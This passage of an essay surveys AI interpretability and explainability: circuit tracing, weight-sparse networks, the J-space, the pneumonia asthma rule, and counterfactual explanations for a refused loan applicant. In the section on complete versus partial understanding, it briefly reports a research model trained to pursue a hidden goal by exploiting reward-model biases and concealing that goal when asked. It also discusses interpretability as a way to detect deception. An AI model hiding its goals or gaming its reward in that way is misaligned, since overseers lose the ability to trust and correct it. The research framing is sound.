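A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. Claude can therefore name basketball as Michael Jordan's sport but decline to name one for the unknown "Michael Batkin". A graph normally shows only active features, so the "can't answer" features don't appear in the graph for Jordan. The researchers found them by comparing the two prompts. They confirmed their account by activating the "known answer" features for the Batkin prompt, and the model then answered that Batkin plays chess.

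Features may also be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them, but each feature covered only some of the contexts. Larger transcoders, which capture more of the computation, tended to have even narrower features. A researcher can combine narrow features by hand for one prompt, but the same group may not fit another prompt.

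### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network that is less tangled from the start. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units.

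The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that still performed well with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those found in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

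Small circuits aren't always understandable, so the researchers studied three by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple.

| Task | How the circuit works | Connections between its main parts and the network |
|---|---|---|
| Close a piece of text with the right quotation mark | One unit detects an opening mark and another registers its type. An attention step copies the type to the end. | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
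| Close a list with one bracket or two | An attention step averages a signal for opening brackets over the text. A later step checks whether the average is high enough for two. | 283 |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | One attention step copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. A later step uses the name to find that place and copies the type. | 100 |

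The researchers were confident in their account of the circuit for quotation marks and reasonably confident about the one for brackets, but they only partly explained the one for the variable. They thought someone might find the quotation mark circuit without knowing the task in advance, but that this would be hard for the other two.

The researchers used their account of the bracket circuit to predict mistakes nobody had seen. The circuit detects nesting from an average that gets smaller as the text gets longer, so the signal for a nested list should fade in a long list. The model did start closing long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. An extra opening bracket in a comment before the list should raise the average, and the researchers used one to make the model close a simple list with two brackets. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability. Predicting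 what the model will do in new circumstances before running it is much closer to de Regt's idea of understanding than tracing a single answer.

These results concern individual behaviours of small models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary ones of comparable ability, and the researchers struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to be able to train the most capable models this way.

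They have also tried to connect a sparse network to an ordinary one by training a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse network and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. They describe these results as preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It tests two sparse models, one trained on code and one on simple stories, and two ordinary models, one trained on simple stories and the other a language model called Pythia-70m. It reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, far more than in the ordinary ones. This is encouraging, but a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute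 differently to each, so explaining individual weights is not enough to explain a behaviour.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (2026), the tool measures how internal activity affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. The researchers call the patterns it finds the "J-space".

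In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place these patterns in a band of layers in the middle of the network. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most remains automatic.

*A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a repost of Anthropic's summary, reports that once the concept "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but did much worse at more complex reasoning. They also found that most of what the model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space.

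This lets an expert see some of the concepts a model is working with, even if they don't appear in its answer. The method covers only part of the computation, and knowing that "France" is active doesn't show how the model arrived at that concept or what it will do next. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside guide to the method, reproduces a small example on an openly available model and notes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

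### Two accounts of one small network

Suppose researchers trace a circuit, test it and find that everything agrees. A different account might have passed the same tests.

The lender could use a network to help check whether applicants own their homes. The input $\text{form}$ is 1 if the applicant claims on the application form to own their home, and the input $\text{registry}$ is 1 if the land registry lists them as the owner. Unit R computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{form} + \text{registry})$, and unit S computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{form} + \text{registry} - 1)$. The lender looks into the application if the score, $R - 2S$, is 1 or more.

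| Form | Registry | R | S | R − S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One engineer says that the network counts the yeses and flags the application if there is exactly one. She reads R as the count and S as a correction that cancels a count of two. Another engineer says that the network checks whether there is at least one yes and whether there are two, then flags the application if only the first is true. He reads $R - S$ as the result of the first check and S as the result of the second. The score is the first result minus the second, since $R - 2S = (R - S) - S$.

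Both engineers predict every result correctly, and both can confirm their accounts by intervening. When the form records yes and the registry records no, the second engineer can set S to 1 and R to 2, which changes the answer to the question "are there two?" but not to "is there at least one?" The score falls to 0, as he expected. The first engineer would have expected the same result, but she would describe the intervention as changing the count from one to two.

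Superposition has already led researchers to accept that a concept may be a combination of units. So if she objects that $R - S$ isn't a unit, they still need another reason to prefer one combination over the other.

Unusual inputs can give a reason to prefer one engineer's explanation. Suppose a clerk enters 0.5 when a record is unclear, and both records are unclear. Then R is 1 and S is 0, so the network flags the application. The first engineer could have predicted this because the inputs add up to 1, but the second would probably have expected no flag, since neither record is a yes. This test isn't available if the inputs are always 0 or 1. Ameisen and colleagues raise a similar concern about their transcoders, which might compute something different from the model on other text even if they matched it perfectly on the training data.

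In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues listed all the candidate explanations for small networks that compute logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could fit the same network. They suggest that people who mainly want to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation.

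In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues criticize causal abstraction, a standard test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. The network passes if researchers can match each of the algorithm's intermediate values to something in the network, so that changing one has the same effect as changing the other. The paper proves that if the matching can be as complicated as one likes, then under reasonable assumptions any network passes for any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed perfectly for an algorithm that solves a task they couldn't do. Researchers therefore have to limit how complicated the matching can be, and the algorithm they find may depend on the limit they choose.

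This makes agreement between different methods more valuable. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition using helices, while Ameisen and colleagues describe it using features for rough sizes and last digits. Ameisen and colleagues think their features are essentially versions of the same method at different levels of precision, but say nothing guarantees that theirs is the simplest way to divide the computation. The two teams also studied different models, so their accounts may differ partly because the models do.

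When more than one account fits a network, there is reason to say which question each can answer. Either account of the lender's network is good enough to predict which ordinary applications the network will flag, but only the first would help an engineer decide what to do about unclear records.

### Understanding everything or enough

Researchers disagree about whether to try to explain a large network completely. OpenAI describes mechanistic interpretability as trying to completely reverse-engineer a model's computations. It concedes that this work has been less immediately useful than reading the reasoning some models write out before answering. But it argues that an explanation at the most detailed level needs fewer assumptions and deserves more confidence.

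A good argument for this goal is that researchers could understand 90% of a model and still miss something dangerous in the other 10%. To show that a model never deceives its users, they need to know about every part that could produce deception, because explaining a few circuits well can't rule it out.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2025 that his field probably won't produce highly reliable safeguards, though he once thought it offered a realistic path to them. Current tools miss features, and researchers have no correct answer to check their accounts against. He thinks models contain some clean structure along with many odd special cases and half-learned rules. It isn't clear whether understanding 99% of such a model would be enough to rule out deception, or how anyone would measure that 99%.

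Nanda still considers the work valuable as one safeguard among several. A detector for a known dangerous feature that takes little compute could run all the time and trigger a closer check. Researchers could also use interpretability tools to find possible explanations for strange behaviour, then test them by other means. For example, Anthropic reports that its researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting the biases of the models that score its answers. The model tended not to reveal this goal when they asked, but their tools found features related to it.

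The two sides disagree less than their goals suggest. Gao and colleagues want to understand models fully, but accept that capable models may do complex things in ways no simple description can capture. They propose building readable models with about the ability of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and looking for mechanisms that also occur in larger models. They also suggest studying only a narrow but important kind of behaviour in the most capable models, such as deception or refusal. Nanda isn't very confident in his pessimism, because he can't predict what large numbers of advanced AI systems could achieve if they did the research.

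On present evidence, Nanda's position is the safer basis for decisions about large models. No one has come close to explaining a large model completely, and the most thorough explanations are of behaviours that researchers picked because they looked simple. But the bracket circuit is a reason to keep pursuing complete explanations, because the detailed account of it revealed a weakness that ordinary networks shared and that a looser account might not have predicted.

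### Understanding held by a team or by another AI

One expert will probably never know every part of a large network, but a group might divide the work. Neuronpedia, a website with tools for examining networks, presents joint work on attribution graphs by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

Dividing the work is easier for a laptop or a game engine, whose parts have known purposes. In a trained network, people have to work out those purposes. Ameisen and colleagues say that their descriptions of features are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. If one researcher tells another that a group of features represents Texas, the second may rely on that label in a case where it's wrong. A team's shared understanding therefore counts as expert understanding to the extent that its members can rely on each other's summaries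 and together predict what the model will do. They can only partly do this, even for the parts of a large network that someone has explained.

Manual analysis takes so much work that it is tempting to hand it over to AI systems. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes manual analysis as the bottleneck and presents software that tests features on specially written prompts, then groups the ones that behave alike. On two circuits for naming capitals, the software's simplified graphs averaged 0.83 on completeness, a score that gives partial credit for explaining a node's most important inputs, and 0.53 on replacement, a score that rewards complete explanations. The paper reports that the groups were easier to interpret than those from methods that compare features geometrically. But capitals are among the best-studied examples, so these results don't show how well the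 software would work on an unfamiliar behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues remark that in the future it may be enough for features to be interpretable to an AI. For some purposes, it could be. If an AI system found a dangerous circuit and removing it stopped the dangerous behaviour, people would benefit even if nobody could follow the analysis. But an expert would have only an explanation of the network, produced by an AI system she might not understand either.

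Batson compares an explanation of this kind to a commentator saying that Serena Williams missed a shot because she was distracted. The explanation makes sense to the audience, but it doesn't describe how her knee and arm moved, and it may not be the real cause. An AI system could write equally sensible accounts of a network, but having it read the graphs from circuit tracing doesn't guarantee understanding either. In experiments by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, giving a language model the results of circuit tracing did not make it better at predicting another model's answers.

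An expert can still learn from an AI's analysis if it is short enough to follow and she can test it. Suppose an AI system had discovered the bracket circuit and told a researcher that the network averages a signal over the text. She could work out for herself that long lists should cause mistakes, then test the network on some. If the analysis instead listed 50,000 features and their connections, she could check a random sample but would have to trust the rest.

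## Why can a model that experts understand stay opaque to a layperson?

Suppose the lender's engineer works out how the 50,000-weight network reaches its decisions. She writes up her findings and her manager files them, but Marta knows no more about her refusal than she did before.

In the 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell traces opacity to three sources. Companies and governments keep models secret to protect them from competitors or from people who would game them. Most people lack the technical skill to read code or mathematics. And machine learning combines so many inputs and weights, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even a skilled programmer with full access to a model may not understand it.

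The engineer has overcome only the difficulty of scale, and only for herself and any colleagues who can follow her work. The lender can still keep her findings secret. Even if it published them, Marta would need to know what a ReLU unit does to understand them.

People sometimes call a model opaque when only some of its audience can't understand it. Swofford and Champod (2022) interviewed people about using algorithms to evaluate forensic evidence. In a reply, *The opacity myth*, Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022) object that one interview question wrongly assumed that not even the developers of forensic machine-learning methods can understand them. If they are right, a juror who can't follow such a method lacks training, and a good expert witness could help. Their reply is about forensic methods, though, and doesn't show that anyone understands a chatbot.

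### The asthma rule

Understanding a model may require knowledge of its subject as well as technical skill. In the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as lower risk, recognizing that the rule was dangerous took medical knowledge in addition to the ability to read it.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

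Another method in the project produced readable if-then rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern arose because patients with asthma were treated aggressively, which usually meant going straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. So they chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma.

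Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which has 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, with a more flexible kind of readable model:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, and $g$ converts it to a scale on which contributions add up. Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of facts, which people can view as a coloured map. The finished model had 46 curves and 10 maps and scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843.

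The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the networks of the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the readable rules didn't mention either condition, so the researchers could tell from the asthma rule that something was wrong with the networks, but not what the other problems were.

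### What the doctor and the engineer each miss

An engineer with no medical knowledge could read the asthma curve correctly and see no reason to object to it. The pattern is in the data, and it makes predictions about new patients more accurate as long as hospitals treat them the same way they treated earlier patients.

A doctor would object immediately, but might misunderstand what had gone wrong. The model predicts who dies after receiving the usual care, while the doctor wants to know who would die without it. She might also suggest deleting the asthma column and retraining the model. That wouldn't fix the problem, because the model could recover part of the pattern from wheezing, another of the 46 facts.

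The curve for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, but the dataset contains no recorded heart rates in that range. Hospital staff apparently treated such rates as normal and entered them as 0, as they did when they took no measurement, and 91% of patients have a 0. A doctor who didn't know this might take the flat stretch to mean that risk doesn't vary between 40 and 120. An engineer would know to ask how many patients each part of the curve is based on, but might not know which rates a hospital would call normal, or that so many living patients couldn't have had a heart rate of 0.

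Even together, the two experts need to know what the model is for. Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that health insurers can use the model as it is, but that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to predict what will happen to patients under existing care, so the asthma rule is not a mistake for them.

The repair also takes judgement. Experts can remove the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but they can't tell from the records how much the risk should rise, because few of these patients went without intensive treatment. Anyone who later reads the repaired model should be told which part of the curve reflects an expert's opinion.

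### What a patient would need

A patient with neither kind of expertise might struggle with the same model for several reasons.

| What she lacks | How it stops her |
|---|---|
| Access | The hospital doesn't show her the model |
| Notation | She doesn't know what a score of 0.35 for her age means |
| The meaning of the features | She doesn't know that "BUN" is blood urea nitrogen, or that a 0 usually means nobody measured it |
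| Medical knowledge | She can't tell whether a curve is plausible |
| Time | She has 56 curves and maps to read before deciding whether to go home |

A layperson who is given one of these still lacks the others. If she learned the notation, for example, she could work out how the predicted risk changes with age. The contribution of age rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those aged 85 or over. With the usual choice of $g$, contributions are on a log-odds scale, so the difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of dying by about 1.8. That would raise a risk of 10% to about 17%. But she still wouldn't know what a high BUN level indicates about her kidneys.

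Broniatowski gives the example of a weather model that takes knowledge of both meteorology and data science to interpret. The model forecasts almost no chance of rain, and a beachgoer with no technical background sets off for the beach. Someone who knows both fields might look at the model's coefficients, recognize the signs of a cold front and make other plans. A data scientist who knew no meteorology could read the same coefficients without recognizing those signs.

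Education can supply notation and medical knowledge, but it can't give a patient or a busy doctor more time or access to the model. These obstacles are easy to confuse because a person who faces any of them will say that she doesn't understand the model.

### Rules that people can read but can't judge

Some rules remain puzzling even to a reader who has everything in the table. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) extends Burrell's list to allow for this. It calls a model inscrutable if people can't make sense of its rules even when they can inspect them. *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) quotes Selbst and Barocas's definition, which describes such rules as too complex and too numerous. A model is nonintuitive if people can understand its rules but the statistical relationships behind them defy intuition.

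Selbst and Barocas distinguish "nonintuitive" from "counterintuitive" and "unintuitive." A counterintuitive result is the opposite of what people expect. An unintuitive result is unexpected but easy to understand once explained. A nonintuitive result is one to which people have no intuition they can apply. The asthma rule was counterintuitive, and doctors could make sense of it as soon as they thought of intensive care.

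The lender's tree might also refuse anyone who filled in the form on a screen 1,366 pixels wide. Marta can understand this rule, apply it, and even get around it by borrowing a different laptop. But neither she nor the loan officer can tell whether it is reasonable. The screen width might indicate a cheap laptop, and so poverty. It might also be a coincidence in the lender's data, or predict repayment for a reason nobody has thought of. The engineer can check whether the pattern holds for new loans. If it does, coincidence is less likely, but that wouldn't settle whether the lender should use the rule.

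According to Selbst and Barocas, an inscrutable model needs a sensible description of its rules, while a nonintuitive one needs an explanation of why the rules are what they are. They think that people who ask for explanations in order to judge a model usually rely on intuition to evaluate the rules described to them. Intuition can pick out obviously good and obviously bad rules, but it is little help with true patterns that nobody would have imagined. Machine learning is most valuable when it finds such patterns.

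A lender could respond by banning every rule that its staff can't make sense of. This might do little harm in lending, given how well two short rules did on FICO's data. A similar ban in medicine could do much more harm, because a strange but reliable pattern could save lives.

A ban would also depend on people recognizing when they really understand a rule. But people are good at inventing reasons, and a reason that could have explained the opposite result just as well is poor evidence for the rule. For example, if applicants with small screens defaulted more often, someone might say that careful people look after their equipment and can afford to replace it. If those applicants defaulted less often, the same person might say that thrifty people keep old laptops.

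Selbst and Barocas recommend examining how developers built a model, as well as the model itself. Developers can document the options they rejected, the limits they worked under and the reasons for their choices. A note with the pneumonia data that outcomes depended on the care patients received would have explained the asthma rule better than the curve did. But such records can show only that developers took care, which doesn't rule out mistakes. Most laypeople would also need help to understand the records.

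### Showing people the coefficients

Zhong points out that people can see information about a model without understanding it, so researchers have to observe people to find out whether they understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did this in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople recruited online, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018).

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. In each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments, eight facts about each one, and the same prices from the model. Only the presentation of the model differed. It used two of the facts for some people and all eight for others, and only some people saw its coefficients. The two-fact version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount.

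The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom saw no model. The others guessed what a model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-fact model's coefficients guessed its predictions most accurately. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without coefficients followed theirs. They would have done better to follow the model, because people's adjustments to the predictions made them less accurate on average.

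The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers invented it, so it had no true price, but the model's figure was clearly too high because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who could see the coefficients followed this figure more closely than people who couldn't ($p = 0.003$). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result. On a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, the two groups showed no clear difference in how closely they followed the model.

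The researchers used the model's coefficients to design the apartment, since these showed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. But seeing the coefficients made laypeople less likely to correct the mistake. The participants can't have needed much expertise to see that three bathrooms are odd in a one-bedroom apartment, though they seem to have been too busy with the numbers to notice.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments themselves before they heard about the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer detectably affected how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, half of 800 people saw a message alerting them to an apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't get the message, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's excessive prices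 than people who didn't, but the message largely eliminated this difference.

People may also have stuck to their earlier guesses about the model's prediction. Those who had seen the coefficients guessed more accurately, and so higher, which could have contributed to the first two results. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers dropped the guessing step from the fourth experiment and still found the effect.

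All four experiments used one kind of model and one task, and the participants had no stake in the apartments. Someone reading about her own loan might pay closer attention. The researchers needed the model's coefficients to find its weakness, so the results don't justify keeping models secret. But they do show that seeing all of a simple model can make people worse at spotting its errors, even when they can predict what it will do.

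Technical training doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two popular interpretability tools and surveyed 197. One of the tools builds additive models like the one for pneumonia. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, compared how people with and without a background in AI read the same explanations. Both groups trusted numbers too much, though for different reasons. An expert on models in general may therefore understand a particular chart little better than a layperson does.

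### Bridges, medicines and credit models

Perhaps it doesn't matter that laypeople can't follow a model. Most of us rely on bridges and medicines without being able to check a bridge's design or say how a medicine works. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers the medical version of this argument. Doctors often don't know how a drug works, and few could explain how a scanner produces its images, yet medicine works reasonably well. Some philosophers conclude that hospitals should judge models as they judge drugs, by their reliability.

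A patient doesn't need to understand everything that affects her. But people have good reason to rely on experts only if those experts know something that supports their claims. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will bear a load. Nobody knows how some drugs work, but a randomized trial can show that patients who take the drug do better than similar patients who don't. So experts can sometimes rely on good evidence that a drug works without understanding how it works.

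Grote replies that a model's test results don't carry over to new settings as well as the results of a drug trial do. A model may fail if a hospital uses different cameras or treats different kinds of patients. He cites a study of models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The models were highly accurate, but many relied on text in the images, the edges of the images or the position of patients' shoulders.

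The pneumonia model is an even better example, because it would have passed ordinary testing. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so the asthma rule made the model look more accurate. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit could also have exposed the mistake, but only by putting patients with asthma at risk, so reading the model was much safer.

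The experts also need to be independent. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. The layperson can consider how well they argue, their credentials, their track records, any interests that might bias them, and whether other experts agree with them. Goldman warns that agreement means little if the other experts are only repeating the first one. The engineer who vouches for the lender's network works for the lender. If the lender hired ten consultants who all relied on the same vendor's chart, Marta would have little more reason to trust the network than if it had hired one.

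A credit model's track record is hard to establish. Everyone can see when a bridge collapses, but a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its records could show very few defaults even if it had wrongly refused thousands of applicants. An outside auditor could get some evidence by having the lender approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay. Marta can't run this test herself, but she can check whether the lender has her income right and, if it publishes the tree, whether her answers lead to a refusal.

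Grote suggests that doctors should mediate between medical models and patients, because interpreting charts and statistics is too great a burden for patients. This is sensible if the doctor can judge the model's advice. Grote distinguishes models that are about as accurate as a doctor from those that are far better, such as some that predict kidney failure from health records. A doctor who doesn't know which facts such a model relies on can't easily tell when to overrule it. Grote cites studies in which software misled clinicians with faulty diagnoses, and others in which junior clinicians deferred to it. If a patient asked for a second opinion, the next doctor might consult the same model.

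A patient could reasonably rely on specialists to understand the readable pneumonia model's curves for her, because doctors and engineers could study them together and a team from another hospital could check their conclusions. Nobody could study or check the lender's network in this way until the engineer worked out how it reached its decisions. Before then, even if Marta had trusted everyone at the lender, nobody could have told her how the network worked.

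## What can an explanation give someone who will never read the model?

Most people who are refused a loan will never read the lender's model, even if they could understand it. They ask why they were refused, and whether the answer is useful depends partly on what they wanted to know.

### What people want to know when they ask why

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller reviews social science research on how people explain things to each other. One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another they had in mind, which he calls the foil. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives such questions the form "Why P rather than Q?"

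Marta's question could have several foils. If she expected to get the loan, the answer is that her income is under 30,000 and she has no guarantor. If she is thinking of her brother, who earns the same and got a loan, the answer is that he had a guarantor. If she is thinking of last year, when she earned 31,000 and got a loan, the answer is that her income has fallen. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about simulatable models) argued that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because it is enough to know what differs between the two cases. A loan officer who doesn't know the income cutoff could still explain why Marta's brother got a loan and she didn't.

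Miller also finds that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and that they select a few causes in a biased way. A letter with two reasons is therefore closer to what Marta wants than a full account of the model, but it also lets the lender choose which reasons to mention.

Explanations are social too, because people fit them to what they think the listener believes. An officer on the phone might learn that Marta blames an unpaid phone bill and tell her that the model doesn't use phone bills, but a standard letter can only correct beliefs that its writer anticipated.

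Miller also found that people find a statistical generalization unsatisfying as an explanation unless they also hear what causes the pattern, which is awkward for machine learning. An applicant told that "applicants with incomes like yours default more often" may still ask why, and the loan tree doesn't contain the answer. An officer might say that borrowers with guarantors try harder because they don't want to let a friend down. That may be true, but it is the officer's theory about borrowers, and Marta could easily mistake it for part of the model.

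### The nearest case with a different result

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a way to answer contrastive questions about a model without describing how it works. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the facts that would have produced a different result. Marta, for example, could be told, "If you had had a guarantor, we would have granted the loan." Anyone can check this against the loan tree.

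The method looks for the altered applicant $x'$ who gets the other answer and is as close as possible to the real applicant $x$. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring closeness by

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of fact $k$: the median distance between people's values and the middle value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people in the data vary a lot in that respect.

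The median income in the lender's file of eight loans is 30,000, and the median distance from it is 8,000, so raising Marta's income by 6,000 has a distance of 0.75. Five of the eight borrowers had no guarantor, so the median for guarantors and the median distance from it are both zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Someone at the lender therefore has to choose a distance for finding a guarantor. If they choose 1, the pay rise is the nearest change, and the lender will tell Marta in its letter to earn more. If they choose 0.5, it will tell her to find a guarantor.

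Neither number reflects Marta's circumstances. She may have an aunt willing to sign tomorrow and no prospect of a raise. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan criticize using the spread of the training data to compare different kinds of change. They also point out that a change in a recorded fact may not correspond to a single action. For instance, if the lender's larger network uses time in the current job, Marta could take a better-paid job and lose points for having just started it.

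The lender can avoid choosing a single counterfactual by sending several, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. The loan tree has only two short ones, so the lender could easily send both. With 200 facts there may be thousands, and someone again has to choose which to send.

If the lender sends Marta only the sentence about the guarantor, and that sentence is true, she knows one thing for certain but little else.

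| What Marta may want to know | What the sentence gives her |
|---|---|
| Would a guarantor have changed this decision? | Yes |
| Would anything else have changed it? | No answer, though another 6,000 of income would have |
| Did the lender apply the same rule to other people? | No answer |
| Is it fair to ask for a guarantor? | No answer |
| Will a guarantor get her the loan next month? | Only if the lender keeps the same model and her other facts don't get worse |

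A different kind of explanation would tell Marta a little about other people. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) distinguishes explanations that contrast a decision with the opposite outcome from those that compare it with a similar case. The lender could tell her about the borrower in its file with an income of 22,000 and a guarantor. But the lender would choose that case as well, and one case can't show that the lender treats everyone alike.

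Counterfactuals can still expose mistakes. Suppose Marta earns 34,000, but the letter says she would have got the loan with an income of 30,000. She can tell that the lender has the wrong figure without knowing anything about the model. The letter about the guarantor would have been equally true of the lender's record, but she would not have found the mistake from it.

### Feeling informed and being able to use what you are told

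An explanation may make a person feel better informed. It may also help her predict what the model will do, notice when it is wrong, or contest its decision. Researchers have mostly measured these effects separately, and an explanation that helps with one often doesn't help with the others.

People can feel informed by an explanation that tells them almost nothing. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people recommendations from a prototype nutrition app. Some saw real explanations, some saw sentences that looked like explanations but conveyed no information, and some saw neither. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The study was small, but it is a good reason not to judge explanations by whether recipients say they liked them.

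Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne (2022) compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones by asking 127 volunteers to predict a simple system's decisions. Causal explanations give the facts that led to a result without saying what would have changed it. People who saw counterfactuals predicted better than those who saw no explanation, but no better than those who saw causal explanations. They were still more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. People also found explanations easier to understand when they were about categories rather than quantities, which suggests that "with a guarantor" is easier for Marta to use than a statement about her income.

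In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Andrew Bell and colleagues (2022) found that readable models had no clear advantage over explained black boxes on two public-policy problems. They measured whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked how well people thought they understood the model. Bell and colleagues suggest that readable models may be harder to understand than people assume, and that extra information may confuse people. The second suggestion fits the apartment-pricing experiments, where people who saw a model's coefficients became worse at correcting its largest errors.

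This is evidence against choosing a readable model just because laypeople are expected to understand it better. It doesn't weaken Rudin's argument, which is mainly about whether an explanation is true.

Noticing the system's errors is harder. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, right or wrong. People who saw explanations did no better overall than people who saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

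Explanations written by language models can have the same effect. In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including the wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even though the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

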